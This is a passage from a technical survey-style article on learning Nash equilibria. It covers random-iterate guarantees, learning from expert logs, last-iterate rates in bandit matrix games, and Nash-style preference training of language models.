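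In each of T rounds, the players simulate M episodes of H steps using their current policies. To keep exploring, each player chooses a uniformly random action with probability α. Four errors add up to a bound on the expected gap, averaged over the rounds:

C₁/√T + C₂γᴴ + C₃/√(Mα) + C₄α.

| Error | Term | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation | C₁/√T | Learning stops before the slope reaches zero |
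| Truncation | C₂γᴴ | Episodes leave out everything after step H |
| Variance | C₃/√(Mα) | The slope estimate averages only M episodes, in which some actions are rare |
| Exploration | C₄α | Random actions keep the players away from their best policies |

More exploration reduces the variance but adds its own error. If all four constants were 1 and γ were 0.95, limiting each error to 0.0125, for a total of 0.05, would take 6,400 rounds of 512,000 episodes each, with 86 steps per episode and α = 0.0125, or about 280 billion simulated steps. Halving the total error would take about 32 times as many steps. With a simulator that can start in any state, the players don't need random actions to explore, and halving the total error takes about 16 times as many steps.

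Barakat and colleagues tested the method with three agents on a five-by-five grid, using 512 episodes of 20 steps per round. In one test, the agents shared the goal of matching a target pattern of visits, and the potential was minus the mismatch. The potential rose from −1.86 to −0.004 in 190 rounds. The paper also reports that the Nash gap fell from 95 to 5.4, but these figures can't be gains from deviating measured on the same scale as the potential, because the potential can't exceed 0 and so no agent could have gained more than 1.86 at the start or 0.004 at the end.

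Judging from the published values, this bound on the gap averages about 0.7 over the run, so the last iterate was much better than a typical random one. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but including the last iterate among the candidates takes little extra work.

### Why the players can't average their policies

In potential games, averaging equilibria can produce a strategy profile that is not an equilibrium, as it did with the two pure equilibria of Chicken. When a game has several states, averaging policies can fail even for a single player. Suppose a traveller can reach a destination by taking the north road and turning left, or by taking the south road and turning right. One policy takes the north road and would turn left on either road. Another takes the south road and would turn right on either road. Both always reach the destination. Averaging their probabilities in each state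 gives a policy that takes each road half the time and then makes the correct turn only half the time.

The traveller could avoid this problem by drawing one of the two policies before setting out. With several players, all of them would have to use the same draw, as the drivers in Chicken would when choosing among saved iterates.

Optimisation researchers face a similar choice. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013) runs a search several times and keeps the candidate solution with the smallest estimated slope. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method for convex problems, which returns the average of the candidates.

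### Seven random draws

Suppose the average gap over a run is at most 0.05. Gaps are never negative, so if more than half the iterates had a gap above 0.1, the average would be above 0.05. Therefore at least half the iterates have a gap of at most 0.1, and a uniformly random iterate has such a gap with probability at least 1/2. The probability that seven independent draws all have gaps above 0.1 is at most (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%, so with probability above 99% at least one of the seven has a gap of at most 0.1.

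Only these seven candidates need evaluation, instead of all 4,000 iterates in the earlier example. If every evaluation is accurate to within 0.02, the candidate with the lowest estimate has a gap of at most 0.14. Anyone who knows the length of the run in advance can also draw the seven rounds before it starts and save only the policies from those rounds.

By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 1/k of the iterates have a gap of k times the average or more. The number of draws needed depends on how close to the average the gap must be.

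| Acceptable gap, if the average is 0.05 | Chance that one draw succeeds | Draws for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0625 | at least 20% | 21 |
| 0.10 | at least 50% | 7 |
| 0.15 | at least 67% | 5 |
| 0.25 | at least 80% | 3 |

No number of draws guarantees a gap below 0.05, because every iterate might have exactly that gap.

The seven draws can come from one run only if the bound applies to that run. Barakat and colleagues' bound for a simulator that can start anywhere applies to a single run with high probability. Their result for ordinary episodes bounds only the expected gap, which also averages over possible runs. Suppose 5% of runs get stuck with a gap of 1 in every round and the rest have a gap of 0. The expected gap is 0.05, but all seven draws from a stuck run are bad, so the chance of failure is 5% instead of 0.8%. In the worst case, the chance of failure could be almost one half.

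The remedy is to draw one iterate from each of seven separate runs, which takes seven times as much learning. *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization* (2013) likewise chooses among the results of independent runs to turn an expected error into a high-probability guarantee. A high-probability bound on the average gap avoids the extra runs. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies such bounds in a broader class of games, where the potential need only be approximate.

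The shortcut needs a small average gap, because random draws can easily miss a single excellent iterate. If one iterate in 1,000 has a gap of 0 and the others have a gap of 0.4, seven random draws will include the good one with probability 0.7%. Raising that probability to 99% would take about 4,600 draws, which is more work than evaluating all 1,000 iterates. Optimistic multiplicative weights had this problem in the two-by-two game, where its best gap was 0.004 but its average gap was 0.13.

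### Evaluating one candidate

To measure a player's deviation gain, the analyst freezes the other players' policies, as in the exploiter tests in poker and Go. If player 1 takes action a in state s and a frozen player 2 takes action b with probability ν(b | s), the probability that the next state is s′ is

Σ ν(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b),

summed over b, where P gives the transition probabilities of the original game. The analyst can solve the resulting single-agent problem from samples:

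1. Simulate episodes with all the frozen policies to estimate the player's present total payoff.
2. Let the player try different actions, with the others still frozen, and use any single-agent learning method to find a good response.
3. Estimate the response's total payoff on new episodes and subtract the present total.
4. Repeat for each player and take the largest gain.

Freezing the other players' policies makes the problem much smaller. With 25 states and three players who have five actions each, the full game has 25 × 5³ = 3,125 combinations of state and joint action, but each player's problem has only 25 × 5 = 125 state-action pairs. As in the exploiter tests, a suboptimal response gives only a lower bound on the gain. In a game this small, the analyst can sample all 125 pairs often enough to bound the best response's payoff from above as well.

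### When there are only logs

The second step is impossible if the analyst has only a log of past play and the log doesn't show what happens after a deviation. Even a log of perfect play can lack this information. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies learners who see the states and actions of experts playing an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum Markov game, but not the payoffs. The paper defines the gap as the sum of the two players' gains from deviating.

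The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which copies how often the experts chose each action in each state and chooses actions uniformly at random in states missing from the log. Freihaut and colleagues prove that the gap is at most proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of logged episodes. C depends on the largest ratio, across states, of how often a best response to the copied policy would visit a state to how often the experts did. Doubling C quadruples the number of episodes needed for the same bound. If a best response reaches a state that the experts never visit, C is infinite and the bound gives no limit on the gap.

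No method that uses only the log can avoid this problem. A later paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), shows this with a three-state game. Player 2 chooses between a safe state, where both players get 0, and a contest that player 1 would win on average with correct play. An expert player 2 therefore always chooses the safe state, so the log contains no data on how player 1 should play the contest.

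For example, suppose these are player 1's payoffs in the contest, with player 2 getting the negative:

| | Player 2 heads | Player 2 tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 heads | 10 | −2 |
| Player 1 tails | −2 | 1 |

Player 1 can earn 0.4 on average, whatever player 2 does, by showing heads 20% of the time. A cloned player 1 shows heads half the time, so player 2 can enter the contest, show tails and win 0.5. If the payoffs for heads–heads and tails–tails are swapped, player 1 should show heads 80% of the time, but the experts' log is the same. The gap is therefore at least 0.5 in one of the two games, whatever mix the learner chooses.

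Entering the contest is a mistake against the real expert and helps only against the copy. The log therefore has to cover more than the deviations a sensible opponent would make against an expert. In Freihaut and colleagues' version, the gap is at least (H − 1)/60 in a game of H steps, however long the log is.

A learner can avoid the problem if it can ask the experts what they would do in new states. MURMAIL, from the first paper, looks for opponents that lead the learner to states where its policy differs most from the expert's. It needs about 256 times as many questions to halve the target gap. MAIL-WARM, from the later paper, needs only about four times as many, and no method can improve on that rate. MAIL-WARM keeps one expert's policy fixed and trains the other player to reach each state in turn, ignoring the game's real payoffs. It then records what the fixed expert does along the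 way, repeats this with the roles reversed, and clones the experts from the new data.

Freihaut and colleagues compared the methods in a game where two players race to a corner of a three-by-three grid. Behaviour cloning's gap levelled off however much data it had, though at a lower value when the experts mixed several equilibria, because their play then covered more states. The gap kept falling for MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, which both queried the experts, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

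## Matrix games learned from one noisy payoff per round: guarantees without measuring the gap

If players' payoffs count while they are learning, choosing a good iterate afterwards helps them little, so they need a guarantee for the strategies they use in every round.

The standard model is a zero-sum game with d actions per player and a payoff matrix that neither player knows. In each round, the players choose mixed strategies, draw a joint action and see one noisy payoff for it. A last-iterate guarantee bounds the gap of the strategies they use in round t, and the strongest kind holds in all rounds at once with high probability. The guarantee has to come from a proof about the algorithm, because measuring the gap during play would require trying joint actions with large gaps, as in Hait and colleagues' three-action game.

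### When players can't see each other's actions

Players often see their own payoff but not the opponent's action. In an example from Maiti and colleagues, a ride-sharing firm sees its own results for the week but not how its competitor matched riders with drivers. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove that not seeing the opponent's action slows learning. Each entry in their game matrix is the probability that the row player loses 1 to the column player, and ε is a small positive or negative number.

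| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even mix, whatever ε is. The row player's equilibrium strategy plays row 1 with probability 0.515 if ε = 0.01 and 0.485 if ε = −0.01. But against an even mix, both rows lose 1/2 on average in both games, so the row player's own payoffs contain no information about ε. If the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, row 1's average loss differs between the two games by 4δε. The row player can therefore learn about ε only when the column player deviates from the even mix, but a last-iterate guarantee requires those deviations to shrink.

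Detecting a difference of 4δε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(δε)². If the guarantee keeps the gap below g, δ can be at most of order g, and the row player has to detect ε of order g. That takes about 1/g⁴ rounds, so g can shrink no faster than t^(−1/4). A guarantee on the expected gap is easier because it allows a few very bad rounds. If the players explore freely in a fraction g of the rounds, they need about 1/g³ rounds, which gives a rate of t^(−1/3).

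Seeing the opponent's action removes the obstacle, because the row player can average row 1's losses over only the rounds in which the column player chose column 1. This average is near 0.657 if ε = 0.01 and near 0.677 if ε = −0.01, even when the column player mixes evenly. About 1/ε² rounds are enough to tell the two cases apart, so a rate of t^(−1/2) becomes possible. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, rates of t^(−1/4), t^(−1/3) and t^(−1/2) give gaps of 0.032, 0.01 and 0.001.

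Firms can usually see each other's prices, and a defender may see which target an attacker chose. When one program controls both players, it can record both actions.

### Guaranteed rates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng gave the first guarantee for players who can't see each other's actions, and they improved it in their 2025 paper on turning average iterates into last iterates. Fiegel and colleagues then reached the t^(−1/4) limit with two methods. One needs a random number that both players share, so that they explore in the same rounds, and the other needs the length of the run in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Each player adjusts their strategy from their own payoffs, with a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability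 approaches zero, which keeps every probability above zero.

For players who do see each other's actions, Hait and colleagues reached a rate of t^(−1/2) in May 2026. In September, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, by Yuheng Zhang, reduced the dependence on the number of actions to the minimum possible.

The table's last column lists the number of rounds each formula gives for a gap of 0.1 with ten actions per player, ignoring constants and logarithms.

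| Source | Sees opponent's action | Gap in round t | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | No | √d × t^(−1/8) | 1 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | No | (d/t)^(1/5) | 1 million |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | No | (d/t)^(1/4), root mean square only | 100,000 |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | No | d² × t^(−1/4) | 1 trillion |
| Hait and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | d²/√t | 1 million |
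| Zhang, 2026 | Yes | √(d/t) | 1,000 |

The fourth row shows that the power of t alone does not determine which bound is smaller. With ten actions, the 2026 method's bound is smaller than the 2025 bound of Cai and colleagues only for gaps below about one ten-millionth. Fiegel and colleagues state only the dependence on t. Zhang calculated the factor of d² from their proof, and a sharper analysis might reduce it.

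Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, also reach a rate of t^(−1/4) without players observing their opponents' actions, but for players who choose from a continuous range. These players see the payoff of their chosen strategies instead of the payoff of one sampled joint action, so the result isn't directly comparable.

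No algorithm can improve on √(d/t) by more than logarithmic factors. If all the columns of the matrix are identical, the column player's choice doesn't matter and the row player faces d slot machines. Finding a machine within ε of the best takes about d/ε² plays in the worst case, even if losses during the search don't count. So when players can see each other's actions, requiring a good strategy in every round slows convergence by at most logarithmic factors.

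### How Zhang's algorithm halves the gap

Zhang's algorithm works in phases. Each phase starts from a baseline joint strategy whose gap is at most a known number e, and ends with one whose gap is at most e/2, which becomes the next baseline. The first baseline is an even mix, whose gap is at most 2 because all payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

Within a phase, the algorithm keeps two joint strategies. The auxiliary strategies do the learning and may be bad. The players never use them directly, but play a weighted average of the baseline and all the auxiliary strategies so far. Each round has four steps:

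1. Draw a joint action from the played strategies and observe its payoff.
2. Estimate what each action would have cost against the opponent's auxiliary strategy. The data come from the played strategies, so this requires importance weighting. An extra term in the denominator keeps the estimates for rare actions from exploding, but makes them slightly too low on average.
3. Add the current auxiliary strategies to the weighted average, which gives the strategies for the next round.
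4. Update the auxiliary strategies by shifting probability towards actions with low estimated losses.

The difficulty is in the second step. Suppose one of the row player's two actions has probability 0.5 in the auxiliary strategy but only 0.01 in the played one. The algorithm rarely observes this action, so it has to give each observation a huge weight. To compensate, it makes the round count for less. It divides each auxiliary probability by the corresponding played one and adds up the results for both players. Here the row player contributes 50 + 0.5, and the column player contributes 2 if its two strategies agree. The round's weight is d divided by this total, capped at 1, which here gives 2/52.5, or about 0.04.

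The fourth step also multiplies each auxiliary probability by a correction factor, the action's old played probability divided by its new one. This holds back actions whose played probability is rising fast, so the played strategy can catch up. In the proof, the correction contributes a negative term that cancels the extra variance from importance weighting. Zhang also shows that rounds with small weights lengthen a phase by at most a logarithmic factor.

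The players never have to evaluate the gap because they can calculate a limit on it from the weights. Let W be the baseline's weight and A the total weight of the auxiliary strategies so far. The gap of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the gaps. The baseline contributes at most We. As in the classic result about average iterates, the auxiliary strategies' contribution depends on the two learners' regrets, and the algorithm's settings keep it to at most We/4 with high probability. The gap of the played strategies is therefore at most

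1.25 × We / (W + A).

If e = 0.4, this limit is 0.5 at the start of the phase, 0.25 when A = W, and 0.125 when A = 3W. The phase ends when A = 3W, with the gap below the target of 0.2. The players know W and A, so they know when to stop. They also halve the allowed failure probability with each new phase, which keeps the chance of any failure during the run below a chosen level.

This certificate is valid only if the payoff matrix is fixed and both players follow the algorithm. If the market changes, the calculated limit on the gap keeps shrinking while the true gap may be growing, and the algorithm has no test to detect this.

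The constants also make the certificate very slow. With two actions per player and 95% confidence, Zhang's formulas require at least 4.8 million rounds for the first phase, which only brings the limit below 1. The limit first falls to 0.1 during the fourth phase, after at least 500 million rounds. A learner who can tolerate bad rounds could instead sample each of the four entries about 4,000 times, solve the estimated matrix, and get the same guarantee for the final strategies after about 16,000 rounds. The players' true gap may fall much faster than the limit, but Zhang's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much faster.

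### Solving the estimated matrix and exploring at random

A simpler approach is to estimate the payoff matrix from past rounds, solve it, and mix the solution with a little random play. Hait and colleagues analyse a version that updates the strategies at the start of each epoch and makes each epoch twice as long as the last. Each player follows the solution with probability 1 − α and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random.

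With ten actions and α = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.01, so even the rarest joint action comes up about once in 10,000 rounds. More exploration improves the estimates but worsens play. Exploration adds a term proportional to α to the gap, and estimation errors add one proportional to d/(α√t). Shrinking α as t^(−1/4) balances the two best and keeps the gap to at most about √d × t^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for Zhang's algorithm.

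Random exploration wastes rounds because it tries bad actions as often as promising ones. Hait and colleagues' main method replaces it with a penalty inside the estimated game, γ × ln(1/p) for each action's probability p. The solution then gives every action some probability, but more to those that look nearly as good as the best. Estimates for low-probability actions are less accurate, and the error could hide a profitable deviation. But the penalty also makes switching to such an action look especially unattractive in the estimated game, by a margin of γ/p. This offsets the larger error as long as no action's probability changes too much between epochs. Most of the proof shows that none grows by more than a factor of 16d.

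Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty method's d²/√t bound beats the bound for random exploration only after d⁶ rounds, which is a million for ten actions. Hait and colleagues tested both methods, and four others that ignore the opponent's actions, on two security games with payoff matrices of 61 by 21 and 39 by 35. They knew the matrices, so they could calculate the gap exactly. The penalty method consistently had the smallest gap in runs of 10 million rounds, even though d⁶ is nearly 2 billion for 35 actions. The factor of d² in the guarantee is therefore probably much too pessimistic.

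### Adding up the gaps

The gaps of all the rounds add up to the cumulative gap, which is T times the random-iterate measure. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, bound it for a method with no deliberate exploration after the start. One learner controls both players and first tries every joint action once. In each later round, it does the following:

1. For each entry of the matrix, draw a plausible payoff from a normal distribution centred on the entry's sample average. The distribution is wider for entries with fewer observations.
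2. Find an equilibrium of the matrix of drawn payoffs.
3. Draw a joint action from this equilibrium, observe the payoff and update that one entry.

Rarely observed entries vary most from draw to draw, so they occasionally look good enough to try.

For a fixed game with a single equilibrium, the expected cumulative gap grows at most in proportion to √T, and only as log T if the equilibrium is pure. Growth is slower in the pure case because players still choose exactly the right actions when the estimated matrix is slightly wrong, whereas at a mixed equilibrium such errors make their mixing probabilities slightly wrong.

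Abe and colleagues also find the exact constant that multiplies √T for large T. It depends only on the equilibrium strategies and the noise. In matching pennies with a noise variance of 1, their formula gives a cumulative gap of about 4.5 × √T. After 10,000 rounds, the cumulative gap is about 450, an average of 0.045 per round.

The gap in the last round can be large even when the cumulative or average gap is small. Hait and colleagues' guarantee covers each round and implies a cumulative gap of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The Thompson sampling result also relies on one learner controlling both sides. Abe and colleagues cite earlier work in which an opponent defeats Thompson sampling by playing so that the learner never sees the payoffs it needs.

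The cumulative gap is also stricter than the usual measures of one player's regret. External regret, which bounds the gap of the average iterate, uses the best fixed action as its benchmark. Nash regret, as Maiti and colleagues define it, uses the game's value. The cumulative gap uses a new best response in every round and counts both players' shortfalls. Suppose the players in matching pennies repeat this cycle:

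| Round | Row | Column | Row's payoff | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 2 |

Both players earn 0 over the cycle, as they would have by always showing heads, always showing tails, or playing the equilibrium. Both kinds of regret are therefore zero for both players, even though the gap is as large as possible in every round. No matter how exploitable a player's strategy is, their Nash regret can be negative if the opponent plays badly enough.

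### Language models as players

Preference training of language models is a game of this kind. Developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. But scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle, which can arise when different people want different things.

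*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) proposed treating the comparison of two responses as a game. Each player is a language model that chooses a response, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that response to the other player's. The two responses are the joint action, and both are visible because the same developer generates them. One person's judgement is a noisy payoff of 1 or 0. At the equilibrium, both players can use the same model, which wins at least half its comparisons against any other model.

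In one example, three groups of people are equally common. Two thirds of all people prefer response 2 to response 1, two thirds prefer 3 to 2, and two thirds prefer 1 to 3. If both players always give response 1, each could raise their win rate from 1/2 to 2/3 by switching to response 2, so the gap, which adds both players' gains, is 1/3. The equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, the equilibrium changes only slightly, but a model trained on reward scores gives a single response every time.

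Munos and colleagues also give a training algorithm with a last-iterate guarantee, which is useful because storing and running many old language models takes a lot of memory and computation. The game includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model, where training starts. In each step, the current model competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. After T steps, the current model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium shrinks as 1/T. The theorem assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate adjustable probability for every response, so it doesn't cover noisy judgements or neural networks.

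Munos and colleagues report win rates instead of the gap in their experiment. They trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2, compare 14 models in pairs. One trained with their algorithm beat all 13 others, including the reward-trained model, against which it won 59.8% of comparisons. Taken at face value, this result gives a lower bound on the reward-trained model's gap. If both players used that model, each could gain 0.098 by switching to the winning model, so the gap in the game without the penalty is at least 0.196 by PaLM 2's judgement. The table gives no positive lower bound on the winning model's gap, because no opponent won more than 47% of comparisons against it. They present the experiment as an illustration, not as evidence that their approach is better than reward training.

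Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study INPO, a method that repeatedly samples responses from the current model, collects noisy judgements on them and updates the model. They show that if the reference model almost never produces some important response, the judges almost never see it, and the model can't learn how good it is, even though both players' actions are observed.

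They construct a game in which every iterate keeps a gap above a fixed constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the total number of samples is at most

δ × exp(1/(4β)) / 4

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million samples. Selecting the best iterate can't help, because all of them are bad. With β = 0.1, though, the formula gives less than one sample, so the result matters only when the penalty is weak.

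ENPO trains a second model to produce responses for which the current model could still be badly wrong. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but the number of samples per iteration grows with the cube of the iteration number. In theory, ENPO returns either a random mixture of its iterates or the one with the smallest gap, but none of its steps estimates an iterate's gap. For a variant that repeatedly solves an estimated game, the cumulative gap grows only as log T.

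For their experiments, Nan and colleagues used a cheaper version, DENPO, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations. They also report win rates and chat scores instead of the gap. These are average win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Penalty β | INPO | DENPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 0.0025, larger steps | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
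| 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

The untrained model scored 28.6%. INPO did well at β = 0.0025, where the worst-case theorem allows it to fail for longer than anyone could train, so the reference model evidently produces good responses often enough. INPO's decline in the last two rows fits the theory, but the step size also increased from row to row, and Nan and colleagues conclude that INPO can't handle large steps. The judge during training was a reward model, which scores each response separately, so the training preferences could not form the cycles that motivate using a game.

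These win rates have the same weaknesses as match results in poker and Go. Training an exploiter against the final model, under the same judge, would give a lower bound on the gap. Because the game is symmetric, one exploiter would be enough for both players. If it won 60% of new comparisons, the gap without the penalty would be at least about 0.2.
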